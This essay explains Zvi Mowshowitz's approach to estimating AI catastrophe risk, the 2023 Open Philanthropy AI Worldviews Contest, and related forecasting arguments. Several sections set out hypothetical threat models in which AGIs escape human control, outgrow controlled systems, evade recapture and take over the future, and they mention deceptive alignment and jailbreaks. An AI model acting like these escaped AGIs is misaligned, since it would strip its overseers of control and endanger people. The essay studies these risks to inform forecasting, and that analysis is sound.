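# Zvi Mowshowitz's "To Predict What Happens, Ask What Happens"

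## The post, its author and the contest question

*To Predict What Happens, Ask What Happens* is a 2023 essay by Zvi Mowshowitz on how to estimate the chance that advanced artificial intelligence leads to catastrophe. He advises working out how events would unfold before deciding whether the result was catastrophic. Mowshowitz had previously worked in fields where a bad probability estimate loses money. Complex Systems' *Bet on it*, a podcast interview with him, covers his career in the card game Magic: The Gathering, professional gambling and equities trading, and his later public writing on covid. He publishes on Substack, WordPress and LessWrong, a forum whose members debate AI risk at length.

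The advice is most useful to readers who accept much of the case for AI risk but still think catastrophe is unlikely. People who think nobody will ever build a dangerous AI disagree with Mowshowitz at an earlier point, and people who put the odds at 90 percent don't need persuading. Others take the danger seriously enough to spend money on it but put the odds at, say, 5 percent. In the spring of 2023, some of them were offering prizes to anyone who could change their minds.

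### The question

The prizes came from Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker that funds work on global health and on catastrophic risks, including those from AI. Open Philanthropy asked entrants to its 2023 AI Worldviews Contest to answer one of two questions. The first was how likely it is that someone will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 1 January 2043. The second was how likely humanity is to suffer an existential catastrophe from losing control of an AGI system, assuming AGI is developed by 2070.

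AGI means, loosely, an AI that can do more or less the full range of human intellectual work. Jason Schukraft and Peter Favaloro (2023), who launched the contest, had in mind an AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, at roughly human cost or less. They also called the concept "notoriously thorny", with reason. In the comments under one of Mowshowitz's companion posts, *The Crux List*, a reader pointed out that LessWrong's members use the word in at least two ways. Some mean a machine that can reason about a wide variety of problems and learn new things, which GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, could already more or less do, while others mean a machine capable of wiping out all humans. The choice of definition strongly affects the answer, because AGI in the looser sense had arrived by 2023 with nothing terrible following,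 whereas the stricter definition already includes much of the danger.

"Loss of control" describes a state in which humans can no longer direct or stop the AI systems that shape events. It need not involve a single runaway machine. When a prospective entrant asked about the question's scope, Schukraft replied that entries could address humanity collectively losing control over "an ecosystem of AGIs". He counted extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and dystopia as recognisable catastrophes. He thought it debatable whether "catastrophe" also covers a civilisation that survives but makes poor use of the resources of the wider universe. Mowshowitz adds an awkward case in which loss of control contributes to extinction without any machine killing anyone. People despair at having lost control, stop having children, and die out over time.

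The second contest question calls for a conditional probability, which is the probability of one thing given that another has happened. Writing A for the arrival of AGI by 2070 and C for the catastrophe, the quantity is

P(C | A) = P(C and A) / P(A).

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrives, a 20 percent chance that catastrophe follows. Their overall probability of AGI by 2070 followed by catastrophe is 10 percent, but their answer to the contest question is 20 percent, because the question is conditional on AGI arriving by 2070. Doubts about whether anyone will build AGI therefore don't affect the answer. Arguing that AGI is far off would lower it only to the extent that a later arrival would leave more time to prepare.

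The contest's two questions use different dates, 2043 and 2070, so multiplying their answers doesn't give a total risk. The second question sets a deadline for AGI but not for the catastrophe, so a slow decline over several generations would count as much as a sudden disaster.

An earlier prize competition run by the Future Fund, another philanthropic funder, included a proposition nearly the same as the contest question, with extinction or a drastic reduction in humanity's future potential as the bad outcome. The fund put the probability at 15 percent and listed 7 and 35 percent as the thresholds for a prize. That competition was defunct by 2023. Open Philanthropy described its own contest as a "spiritual successor" and accepted work first posted as early as 23 September 2022, partly because it hoped that people who had begun essays for the older prize would now publish them.

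### The judges and the rules

The contest accepted entries from 9 March 2023 until just before midnight, US Eastern time, on 31 May. The six prizes totalled $225,000: two first prizes of $50,000, two second prizes of $37,500 and two third prizes of $25,000. Over three rounds, the judges screened entries blind for good faith, selected at least 24 finalists, and chose the winners.

Under Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Official Rules*, judges marked each essay from 0 to 10 on how far it changed their beliefs about the arrival of AGI or the threat from it (67 percent of the weight) and how far it clarified the underlying concepts (33 percent). An essay with 9 for changing beliefs and 3 for clarity would total 7.02, while one with the marks reversed would total 4.98. An essay that clarified a disagreement without changing any judge's beliefs was therefore at a disadvantage, even though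 the contest announcement listed identifying a crux (a question whose answer, if it changed, would change someone's conclusion) as one way to inform a panelist. Length could also lower a score, since the announcement warned that judges would find it harder to engage with anything over 5,000 words. *The Crux List* alone is well over that limit, which may be part of why Mowshowitz kept it separate from the essay.

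The panelists came from Open Philanthropy, which kept their names secret so that entrants would not tailor their essays to any one person's beliefs. It did publish the range of their estimates, which ran from about 10 to about 45 percent for AGI by 2043, and from about 5 to about 50 percent for catastrophe given AGI by 2070. The second range is remarkably wide for a group of colleagues, given that Open Philanthropy says its published work on AI broadly represents their views.

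Some readers of the announcement objected to the choice of judges. One of them, whom another commenter identified as David Thorstad, argued that effective altruists, whose movement is close to Open Philanthropy, hold strong and niche views on AI, and that a panel drawn from the wider field would give the contest more credibility. He later added that self-selected groups of like-minded people are especially prone to groupthink, and that a contest judged from inside was likely to confirm what the group already believed. The organisers replied that they shared the worry about groupthink and had considered outside judges, but decided against them because they wanted the essays to update their own thinking, which outsiders could not easily judge. This seems a fair defence of the contest as a way for a grantmaker to test its plans. It is a weaker defence of the results as a guide to which arguments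 are sound, and it means that an essay's success depended on what these judges had not already considered.

### The winners

*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, September 2023) reported 135 submissions and named six winning entries. Two of them won first prizes. One was *AGI and the EMH*, by Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, on what financial markets imply about the arrival of AI (EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis). The other was Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The "sharp left turn" is a feared scenario in which an AI's abilities suddenly leap and it stops behaving well.

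The second prizes went to David Wheaton for *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, about AIs that feign good aims during training, and to Zach Freitas-Groff for *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, which draws starting probabilities from classes of past cases. The third prizes went to Michael Cohen for *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* and to Alex Bates for *'Dissolving' AI Risk*. Outside the contest, Open Philanthropy also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its write-up of a 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risks. Open Philanthropy considered the write-up the best recent challenge to its own view of AI.

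Mowshowitz is not on the list, though he very probably competed. He describes the subject of *The Crux List* as the likelihood of a catastrophe from loss of control of AGI, including its likelihood "conditional on AGI being developed", which is close to the contest's wording. A commenter under that post also compared its contents with "my own contest entry", as if the post were an entry too. Neither detail proves that he submitted the essay. If he did, the lack of a prize is weak evidence of its quality. Schukraft wrote that a different panel could reasonably have picked different winners, and that the judges did not endorse every argument in the essays they chose. In some cases they rewarded a crisp argument for a conclusion they rejected.

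Most of the winning titles suggest less danger or a later AGI, and one reader asked whether Open Philanthropy had become less worried about AI. Schukraft replied that the organisation had no single view, and that he would not read the winning entries as "collectively moving our views a ton" even among the employees who served as judges. He said it was unsurprising that the winners were more sceptical of AI risk than the organisation's staff, because the contest was meant to find the best challenges to its outlook.

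The reply explains why the winners disagreed with the judges, but not quite why the winners leaned the same way as one another. The highest estimate on the panel was about 50 percent, so a strong argument for 90 percent would have challenged every judge, and Mowshowitz argues in that direction. Perhaps few good entries argued that way, or perhaps the judges already knew the pessimistic arguments well and found less new in them. The reply is also slightly at odds with a scoring rule that gave two thirds of the marks for changing a judge's beliefs, although an essay could have beaten 129 others on that criterion without changing those beliefs much.

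### Why the list of cruxes is so long

Mowshowitz wrote three companion posts on the same problem. In *The Crux List* he collects questions on which he is very unsure or has met strong disagreement, and where changing one's mind could plausibly alter one's estimate of the risk. In *Stages of Survival* he describes the routes from a world without AGI to one that AGIs control, and considers where humanity could stop and be safe. In *Types and Degrees of Alignment* he distinguishes the things people mean by "alignment" (roughly, how well an AI's conduct fits what people intend or value) and asks how much alignment would be enough to avoid catastrophe. He also wanted to write a post on how hard alignment would be to achieve, but ran out of time.

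The first of these is very large. It includes questions about whether great intelligence confers much of an advantage at all, how hard robotics will be, whether governments would tolerate the economic damage of hunting down an AGI loose on the internet (and how long people would accept switching the internet off to do it), how far fear of China will lead governments to push AI forward instead of restraining it, and whether anyone can know anything about the future. Mowshowitz had not been able to reduce the list to a few core questions, and he thought this reflected the problem itself: "There is no compact central disagreement". People start from different instincts, experience and knowledge, they focus on different parts of the problem, and the parts affect one another.

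The contest panel's estimates illustrate how this could work. They ranged from 5 percent, or odds of 1 to 19, to 50 percent, or even odds, so the highest odds were 19 times the lowest. One large disagreement could produce that gap, but so could ten small ones that each multiplied the odds by about 1.34. If there were ten, someone who won one of the arguments outright would move the most optimistic panelist only from 5 percent to about 6.6 percent. Mowshowitz says real disagreements interact in complex ways, so they would not multiply this neatly. Still, the arithmetic suggests why two careful people can settle one point and barely change their estimates.

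It also suggests an objection, which a commenter raised under *The Crux List*: "If everything is a crux, is anything a crux?" Mowshowitz answered, "No, not in general, which is one of the main points." He had written the list partly to show that addressing any single thing would not dispose of a large portion of the debates, objections and questions. He thereby gives up the stricter sense of "crux", in which settling a crux settles the dispute. Most items on the list could shift an estimate, but few could overturn one alone.

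The commenter with a contest entry doubted that some of the items mattered much even in the weaker sense. Mowshowitz agreed that many were unlikely to be crucial to the overall picture, but said he included them because people had relied on them in real arguments or because they could change his own model in ways that might matter. The list is therefore a good record of what people dispute, but it doesn't show well which disputes matter most, and Mowshowitz advises against reading it straight through. He recommends that readers who want to work out the future, rather than find the source of a disagreement, take a scenario and ask what happens in it.

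## Describing what happens before judging the outcome

Following this advice takes some discipline, because most people already have a verdict in mind. They would have to start instead with a specific situation, such as a world where many people have capable AGIs that still obey them. Next they would ask what those AGIs can do, and what people, companies and governments would do about it, given what they know and want. They would repeat these questions as those actions changed the situation, and ask whether the result was a catastrophe only after events had settled.

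Describing what happens first guards against a habit that Mowshowitz describes in *The Crux List*. People often ask how likely an event is under some conditions, and he thinks many of these questions come from hope, or from backward chaining, his term for choosing a tolerable ending and working back to whatever would produce it. Someone who wants AGIs to leave humans alone can find several reasons why they might, such as respect for property rights or an interest in humans. Each reason is possible, and having several is reassuring, but the person has not yet asked what AGIs in that position would probably do. Mowshowitz's examples are mostly hopeful, but someone who is sure of doom can reason backward in the same way.

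Backward chaining is still a sensible way to plan. In *Stages of Survival*, Mowshowitz advises readers to find an end state that is both stable and tolerable, then chart a path to it. He also tried there to find ways out of bad situations, however implausible, so *Stages of Survival* is better read as a survey of possible end states than as a forecast. *To Predict What Happens, Ask What Happens*, which he names there as his contest entry, concentrates on the questions most likely to change the judges' minds.

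### Five endings and eight states

Mowshowitz calls the scheme in *Stages of Survival* a "fake framework", a simplification to use where it helps and ignore elsewhere. It has five possible endings. The world may permanently do without AGI. He calls this the Dune solution, after Frank Herbert's novels, in which humans have outlawed thinking machines. Humans may keep control of AGIs indefinitely and avoid catastrophe, or keep control and cause a catastrophe themselves. AGIs may also take control, with either acceptable or catastrophic results.

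The world passes through some of eight states on the way to an ending. A "base model" here is an AI system that has just finished its main training run, and "scaffolding" is software that people build around it so that it can plan, use tools and act.

| State | Situation |
|---|---|
| (a) | No base model could become an AGI without a new training run |
| (b) | A base model could become an AGI with enough scaffolding, but nobody knows how |
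| (c) | Such a model exists and somebody knows how |
| (d) | AGI exists, under human control |
| (e) | Some capable AGIs are outside human control |
| (f) | Most AGIs are outside human control, yet humans control the future |
| (g) | AGIs control the future |
| (h) | AGIs also spread through space, taking resources as they go |

States (b) to (g) also take a number. In (b) to (d), it shows how many people have access. A 1 means a single closely held system or group of systems, a 2 means a few with restricted access, and a 3 means access is wide open. In later states, it shows roughly how many AGIs or groups of AGIs there are. In 2023, Mowshowitz thought the world was probably in (a). He expects the world to move mostly down the table and from lower numbers to higher ones, and he thinks reversals are possible but difficult.

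A reader objected that the scheme takes very powerful AGI for granted. The reader suggested that an AGI might only match one Einstein, need half a data centre's computing and have little room to improve itself, leaving the world much as it was. The objection has some force against the later states, but this scenario fits the earlier ones better than the reader allowed, since few people could have an AGI that needs half a data centre. Such a world might stay in d1 or d2 because AGI is too expensive, a possibility Mowshowitz himself mentions. The example shows why the question of what the AI can do has to come early, and why cost is part of the answer.

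### Following one world

In d3, AGIs are available to many people, and all of the AGIs are under human control. A generous starting point for this case also assumes that the technical problem of alignment is solved well enough that anyone who wants to keep control of an AGI can.

If someone released an AGI in this world, it could do a great deal. *The Crux List* includes selling services, writing software, trading, starting businesses and hiring people, as well as scams, hacking and blackmail. Many of these activities are legal, and an AGI could do some of them without anyone realising it was loose.

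So would anyone let one go? Mowshowitz is confident that someone would. Sydney was the internal name of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, whose emotional outbursts in early 2023 prompted some users to try to "free" it, and he doubts that any ordinary deterrent would stop such people, even one that every country enforced. Numbers make the difficulty plainer. If a million people each had an AGI, and each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of deliberately releasing it, the chance of a year without any release would be

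(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 37 percent,

and the chance of five such years in a row would be under 1 percent. These are made-up figures, and they treat people's choices as independent. But the world can stop at d3 only if releases are essentially impossible, since making them rare isn't enough. People would need to have the use of an AGI without the ability to free it. Even a perfect technical lock leaves a gap that Mowshowitz points out, which is that an owner may simply decide to do whatever the AGI asks.

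Another option is to make release illegal and hunt down the AGIs that escape, but a world that does this has already moved to e3. In e3, some AGIs are uncontrolled, but the balance of power still favours those that humans control. One escape is not a catastrophe, but for the world to stay at e3, the uncontrolled share of total AGI capability has to stop growing. That depends on the rates of escape, recapture and growth. Suppose that each year 1 percent of controlled capability escapes and humans regain control of 9 percent of uncontrolled capability. If the two kinds otherwise grow equally fast, the uncontrolled share settles at 10 percent. If uncontrolled systems instead grow 20 percentage points a year faster, because they needn't wait for human approval or obey the law, their share settles at about 59 percent with the same rates of escape and recapture.

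This model is not Mowshowitz's, but it helps explain the remedies he considers. Governments could cut uncontrolled AGIs off from business opportunities, or tax and penalise them so heavily that competition among them drives their profits to zero and leaves them no resources to expand. He thinks this would take very strong international coordination and highly intrusive enforcement, and he notes that similar efforts against unintelligent software have had limited success. Uncontrolled AGIs could also pay people to front for them, and an investigator might struggle to show whether the person was running the AGI or the other way round.

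The controlled AGIs might help humans keep their share of influence. Some people rely on the "strategy-stealing assumption", roughly that humans with comparable AIs can copy whatever an uncontrolled AI does to gain influence. Mowshowitz questions how far this holds if the controlled AGIs have to follow laws that the others ignore. His doubt seems reasonable, and it suggests avoiding rules that slow only the obedient systems, since they would widen the growth gap in the model above. He thinks e2, where only a few groups have AGIs, would be easier to sustain because fewer groups would have to control their systems.

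If containment fails, the world may pass through f3, where most AGIs are outside human control but humans somehow still decide the future. Mowshowitz includes this state mainly for completeness. It could last if the AGIs' makers had reliably built them not to take over, if competition kept them from accumulating capital while humans kept control of taxation and enforcement, or if the AGIs could not coordinate with one another. He finds all of this implausible and says that anyone who expects f3 to last long disagrees with him on a crux, or at least on definitions.

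That leaves g3, in which many AGIs compete and together control the future. For humans to survive, something must stop the AGIs from taking the resources that humans live on. Goodwill towards humans uses up some of an AGI's own resources, and under competition the AGIs that show it may lose out to those that don't. Alignment would therefore have to last through many fast generations of change, a far stricter requirement than the one at the start of the example. A single dominant AGI would face less of this pressure and could be more generous. Without alignment, humans would need some lasting advantage over AGIs, or a place within whatever system of property and law the AGIs kept among themselves. *The Crux List* raises the more hopeful possibility that keeping humans alive would take very little compared with the resources of the wider universe. Whether that is enough depends on how much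 would be needed early, while resources are still scarce and competition is fierce.

The danger in this example comes from wide access to AGI and competition, even though nobody builds an AGI that hates people and the alignment problem is solved, in a modest sense, from the first step. A reader who finds the outcome too gloomy can now identify the step they think is wrong, perhaps the growth gap or the disadvantage of being generous.

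### What people would actually do

Many scenarios are weakest in predicting how people would respond. In *Stages of Survival*, Mowshowitz calls it highly uncertain whether humans who noticed an AGI loose on the internet would do whatever it took to shut it down, or would have the means, even if the AGI put up no defence. Forecasters easily assume that they would and could. Somebody would have to notice the problem, be believed, and get governments to spend money and override their own rules, possibly across borders. The AGI may be making money for people who want it to continue, and some country may offer it shelter. Mowshowitz expects the obstacles to slowing AI development to recur here, often in a worse form.

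Mowshowitz warns against treating humanity as a single player with a strategy. People act on what they expect to happen, and in his view many of them refuse to think concretely about AGI and rely on familiar rules of thumb instead. A forecast therefore has to include their mistaken beliefs. It also has to allow for the possibility that a "warning shot", an AI accident small enough to survive but alarming enough that it could change behaviour, changes little because everyone redefines what would have counted as a warning. *The Crux List* asks whether this has already happened, and how many times.

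Events in 2023 gave both optimists and pessimists some support. In the week that Mowshowitz posted the essay, the heads of the three leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which would have seemed far-fetched a few years earlier. They also kept building more capable models. An optimist can say that public recognition of a danger usually comes before action on it, and that a frightening enough system would make governments willing to do things they now rule out. A pessimist can reply that the signatories understood the danger as well as anyone and still found reasons to continue. The pessimist's reading fits Mowshowitz's warning better, but signing a statement requires little sacrifice, so the episode is poor evidence of what the same people would do in an emergency.

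Mowshowitz also avoids the mistake of assuming that everyone will always blunder. He says one could be relatively optimistic about a world that deliberately stayed in (a) for a time and then resumed, because it would have shown that it could recognise the danger and coordinate. But he adds that such a world may have become so cautious because its alignment problem was visibly hard.

### When the verdict comes

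Suppose two people agree on how likely each outcome is. They give a 40 percent chance to humans flourishing, 20 percent to a comfortable but permanent dictatorship, 10 percent to humanity dwindling away slowly and by choice, and 30 percent to AGIs killing everyone. One of them counts only the last outcome as a catastrophe and reports a 30 percent chance of catastrophe, while the other counts everything except flourishing and reports 60 percent. Evidence about AI won't settle this difference, because they disagree only about which outcomes count as catastrophes.

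The disputed cases in *The Crux List* include permanent dictatorship, pleasant and voluntary extinction, and futures in which humanity never seeks the stars, lives at subsistence level under competitive pressure, or keeps highly intelligent AGIs enslaved. Mowshowitz cites a Twitter thread in which people disagreed strongly about most of 20 concrete scenarios. He thinks giving each future a numerical value would be more correct than sorting futures into catastrophes and the rest, though he admits this complicates matters.

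The contest question covered only catastrophes due to loss of control, so answering it also required separating these from other AGI-related catastrophes. For example, an AGI might carry out a human's order to cause a disaster, or countries might fight a ruinous war to stop one another from losing control of their AGIs. Given AGI by 2070, the contest entry *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* estimated about a 6 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control and about a 12 percent chance of any AGI-related existential catastrophe.

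John David Pressman took the complaint further in *Varieties of Doom* (2025). In private, he had sometimes given 12 percent as his P(doom), or probability of an AI catastrophe, but he felt that the number didn't match any particular belief he held. He separates seven outcomes that people group under the word "doom". They include people losing their sense of purpose because machines do everything better, populations shrinking as states come to rely on machine soldiers and workers, a humanlike AI species wiping humans out and replacing them, and a "paperclipper" AI turning everything into something worthless.

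The distinction between the humanlike successor and the paperclipper matters a great deal to Mowshowitz. He supposes that the successor might make the future 70 percent as valuable as humans would have made it, though he still calls deliberately creating it an atrocity. A 10 percent chance of the successor then means an expected loss of 3 percent of the future's potential value, compared with 10 percent for an equal chance of the paperclipper, even though P(doom) is 10 percent in both cases. Many people would reject the 70 percent figure, particularly if they care more about people now alive than about who settles the galaxy, but they would know which assumption they disagreed with.

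Pressman also objects to how people use P(doom) in arguments. He imagines someone in 1900 who puts the chance of doom from the greenhouse effect at 20 percent. An opponent concludes that industrial machinery must be banned at once, and when the first person disagrees, accuses them of gambling with everyone's lives. The 20 percent figure doesn't specify how the harm would happen or how long it would take, and whether a ban makes sense depends on both. *Varieties of Doom* acknowledges a defence of P(doom) as a quick way to learn whether someone takes the risk seriously. It probably works for that, but it is much less useful for choosing a policy. Pressman's own outcomes are also hard to separate, since he says that people who stop believing in one tend to move their anxiety to another.

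### Winning without foreseeable moves

An older argument is that we can predict an outcome without working out the events that lead to it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to argue that advanced AI could destroy humanity, made the underlying point in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). He could predict that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, would win a game without being able to predict his moves, because he knew Kasparov was trying to win and trusted his ability to do so. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport may be unable to guess a single turn and still be confident of arriving there. If AGIs become much more capable than humans, perhaps we can predict that they will get their way without predicting how.

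This is a good argument against one use of scenarios. Showing that one plan for an AI takeover would fail is little evidence that humans would stay in control, just as refuting one chess opening doesn't keep Kasparov's opponent from losing. People who write scenarios about an AI smarter than they are should expect to get its moves wrong.

But the prediction about Kasparov relies on his wanting to win, and on the game having fixed rules and one opponent, as well as on his skill. Similarly, the visitor in the car has to know that the driver is heading for the airport. Much of the dispute about AGI is over what AGIs would be aiming for, and from their skill alone we can infer only that they will tend to get what they want, which might include a comfortable life for humans. The number of players is also uncertain. In d3, many AGIs work for different people towards different ends, and their competition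 could produce a result that none of them was aiming at.

The two approaches therefore work best on different parts of the problem. Yudkowsky's reasoning applies once a capable system is pursuing a known goal against weaker opposition. Working forward step by step can help establish whether the world reaches that point, who has access to the systems by then, and what people have already given up. This doesn't require predicting individual moves. In the example above, the outcome depended on whether AGIs like the escaped one grew faster than humans could bring them under control, not on how it earned its first million dollars.

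## Checking the reasoning behind a low estimate

A forecaster can work carefully through a scenario and still reach a low estimate for a bad reason, such as changing the meaning of a word halfway through or treating one unlikely route to disaster as the only one. Mowshowitz's companion posts therefore include questions about the forecaster's own reasoning. He ends *Types and Degrees of Alignment* by urging readers to think through the concrete details themselves rather than rely on metaphors, a sense of what is normal, or the views of people around them. These habits can lower an estimate, though most of them can also raise one.

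### What "alignment" means

One short argument for optimism has two premises that are both plausible only if "aligned" means something different in each. The premises are that AI companies already know how to align their models and that aligned AGIs would not wipe out humanity. The conclusion drawn from them is that the companies' AGIs probably won't wipe out humanity.

The first premise is plausible for what Mowshowitz calls fragile alignment. Developers use instructions and examples to show a model roughly how they want it to behave. It mostly behaves that way in ordinary conditions but often doesn't in conditions unlike its training, and users find tricks ("jailbreaks") that developers have to block one at a time.

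The second premise requires a stronger form of alignment. An AI with friendly alignment cares enough about humans, and what they value, to spend resources on them, or at least to avoid destroying them as a side effect. An AI with human-level alignment cares about at least some people in roughly the same ways, and roughly as much, as people typically care about one another, and it is about as hard to push into bizarre behaviour as a person is. Robust alignment is more demanding still, because the AI has to keep behaving well under deliberate disruption and in conditions far from its training.

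Human-level alignment may be less reassuring than it sounds. Most people are decent most of the time, but they spend very little on strangers, and they behave well partly because others can retaliate. In *The Crux List*, Mowshowitz asks how much human niceness depends on peculiarities of our brains or of the environment we evolved in, and how much is just our habit of calling our own norms nice. An AGI that cared about humanity as much as a typical citizen cares about the people of a distant country would not set out to hurt us, but it might build on our farmland if it needed the space and nobody could stop it. Competition among AGIs could then wear down even this mild concern, as in the g3 world.

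A commenter objected that Mowshowitz's categories don't belong together. "Fragile" names a weakness of one engineering method, while "friendly" and "human-level" describe how a finished system behaves. The commenter argued that several fragile methods might combine into a robust system. This is a good point. Finding a hole in every safeguard doesn't prove that the whole system will fail, because the holes also have to line up. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* offers a related hope that AIs with alien motivations might be like image classifiers, which make mistakes no person would make yet can be reliable enough for real use, even outside their training conditions. The comparison is weaker where a single mistake could be permanent, because people can usually recover from a misread image.

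The meaning of "alignment" can shift in a pessimist's argument too. *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* says that readers of Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom can easily come to think that solving alignment means learning to build AIs we would happily trust with almost unlimited power. It rejects this standard and instead takes avoiding a takeover by misaligned AIs as one of its goals. Showing that nobody can meet the higher standard therefore doesn't show that AIs will take over.

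### Surprises

Forecasters must also decide what to assume about events they haven't thought of. *The Crux List* describes two opposite defaults for a highly uncertain future. One is that things will probably work out, because humanity is still here and nobody has established a particular dangerous scenario. The other is that disaster is likely, because most possible arrangements of matter contain no people and most random changes are for the worse.

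Some invented numbers show how much the choice matters. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent, but also sees a 20 percent chance of a surprise so large that their reasoning no longer applies. If they would then call the outcome a coin toss, their overall estimate should be

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50% = 14%.

Someone who puts catastrophe at 5 percent might allow a 20 percent chance of a large surprise. If they think catastrophe is 80 percent likely in that case, their total estimate rises to 20 percent. To stay at 5 percent, they must believe that surprises are no more dangerous than the future they had in mind. With the same 20 percent allowance, and a 50 percent chance of catastrophe after a surprise, an estimate of 95 percent falls to 86. Unknown events should therefore trouble anyone who is nearly certain that catastrophe will or won't happen.

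*Success without dignity* starts from a more hopeful default. It holds that "Luck could be enough" to avoid an AI takeover, and that anyone who disagrees must make the case. That is a good reason to doubt an estimate of 99 percent, but only a weak reason to accept 5 percent, because luck could also fall short.

### Counting the paths

People often reach a low estimate by writing down one route to disaster, giving each step a probability and multiplying. *The Crux List* asks whether, when someone has to provide a particular scenario, others may multiply the probabilities of its steps, and whether they may assume that things will go the other way if that scenario doesn't occur. Both questions apply to predictions of safety as well as danger.

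The numbers in this example are made up and are not estimates of the real risk. Suppose one path to catastrophe has five steps, each with a 60 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of completing the path is 0.6^5, or about 7.8 percent. There may be other paths, so the total chance of catastrophe could be higher.

| Assumption | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| One path of five steps at 60 percent each | 7.8 percent |
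| Four such paths, independent of one another | 27.7 percent |
| Four such paths, fully correlated | 7.8 percent |
| Survival needs five things at 80 percent each | 67 percent |

The second figure is 1 − (1 − 0.078)^4, the chance that at least one of the four paths happens if they are independent. If the paths are fully correlated, either all four happen or none does, so the extra three don't raise the probability. A forecaster who lists many routes to disaster should therefore check whether they all depend on the same doubtful assumption.

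Correlation between the steps of a single path has the opposite effect. After four bad things have happened, a fifth is usually more likely. If the first step has a 60 percent chance and each later step has a 90 percent chance given the ones before it, the chance of completing all five rises to 39 percent. Someone who judges each step as though the earlier ones had not happened will estimate too low a chance.

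In the last row, multiplying the probabilities lowers the chance of survival. Survival needs five things to go right, and although each is fairly likely, all five go right only 33 percent of the time. *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* uses a list of such hurdles to support an estimate of catastrophe above 90 percent, including the need for the first teams with access to AGI to care about alignment in the right ways. If the chance of clearing each hurdle is 80 percent, it takes 11 hurdles to push the chance of catastrophe past 90 percent. It is easy to reach 11 by splitting one difficulty into several, and people who want a low estimate can split a path to disaster in the same way.

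In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen argues that many people consider only one path to disaster, in which artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than humans, goes rogue. They find this implausible, and he thinks they mistakenly dismiss the whole risk as a result. He thinks the fundamental danger is the raw power ASI would confer, along with lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. The contest question excluded disasters that people cause with AIs they still control, but an estimate of the total danger has to include them.

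### Stories of survival

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways humanity could survive over a few thousand years and ask how each could fail. In the first, scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. In the second, humanity bans the research. In the third, extremely powerful AIs exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity. In the fourth, people can reliably detect and disable any AI that aims to destroy humanity.

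Only one story has to come true, so the stories work like layers of Swiss cheese, where a hazard gets through only if it finds a hole in every slice. For each layer, the three philosophers suppose that the earlier ones have failed and ask how likely the next is to work. The chance of destruction is then

P(doom) = f₁ × f₂ × f₃ × f₄,

where each f is the chance that a layer fails, given that the earlier ones already have. As an illustration, if every layer has a 50 percent chance of failing, the result is 6.25 percent. If the layers have success rates of 40, 20, 40 and 30 percent, it is about 20 percent.

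Cappelen and colleagues conclude that optimists would need unreasonable confidence in their survival stories to rule out any significant risk. With four equally reliable layers of protection, each must succeed at least 68 percent of the time to get the risk below 1 percent. That rate is more demanding for the later layers, because it applies to a world where the earlier ones have failed. If no scientific barrier has stopped AI progress and no ban has held, many groups may be racing one another with very capable systems. Cappelen and colleagues expect AIs' goals to conflict with ours, because resources are scarce and humans will be trying to control them. They also argue that oversight must become more reliable as AI becomes more powerful, and that there are limits to how reliable people can make it.

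The long time frame makes this much harder. Even an oversight system with a 0.1 percent chance of failing each year has a 63 percent chance of failing at least once in a thousand years. Part of any gap between these estimates and a forecast for the next few decades comes from the difference in time frame.

The contest question also assumes that AGI exists, which removes much of the first layer. Scientific barriers might still prevent superintelligence, but Cappelen and colleagues argue that millions of AIs at roughly human level, controlling much of the economy and weapons, could be dangerous enough even without it. In the example with 50 percent at every layer, removing the first layer entirely raises the risk from 6.25 to 12.5 percent.

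A single calculation can also combine layers and hurdles. Suppose AGI exists, a ban on anything stronger has a 20 percent chance of working, alignment requires five things that each have an 80 percent chance of going right, and oversight has a 30 percent chance of working if the ban and alignment both fail. The chance of catastrophe is then 0.8 × 0.67 × 0.7, or about 38 percent, compared with 67 percent for the hurdles alone and 12.5 percent for the even-odds layers. Working through events is a good way for a forecaster to choose between these structures, because it helps show which protections can substitute for one another and which must all hold.

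Cappelen and colleagues say their approach puts the burden of proof on sceptics, who must explain how humanity survives. Vredenburgh says in a commentary that most discussions assume humanity will survive and then look for catastrophes, whereas Cappelen and colleagues assume that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then look for ways to avoid this. She thinks this reversal gives better grounds for the resulting probabilities. It does help expose unstated optimistic assumptions, but assuming destruction at the start is not evidence that it is likely.

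### Convincing detail

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the conjunction fallacy in a 1983 paper. They told people about Linda, a former philosophy student who cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Most people thought it more likely that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, and in general

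P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

Tversky and Kahneman found the same error among people at a forecasting conference. One group judged the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another group judged the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a break in relations, and on average gave it a higher probability. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the scenario more convincing even though adding another event made it less probable.

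This is a good objection to taking a probability from a vivid scenario. A detailed account of an AI bribing a laboratory worker to make a virus should seem less likely than the bare claim that an AI causes a pandemic. The account can still be used to check whether the steps follow, or as one example from a large class. A critic who calls the detailed version improbable is right, but that tells us little about how likely the whole class is. Stories in which humanity survives need the same discount. A future in which each generation of AI aligns the next while governments enforce a treaty becomes more convincing with each added detail, but also less likely, as in the invasion of Poland example.

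### Updates and rules of thumb

Another error is to accept new evidence about one part of the problem but leave the rest of the estimate unchanged. Someone who comes to expect AGI ten years sooner should usually also expect less time for alignment research and regulation.

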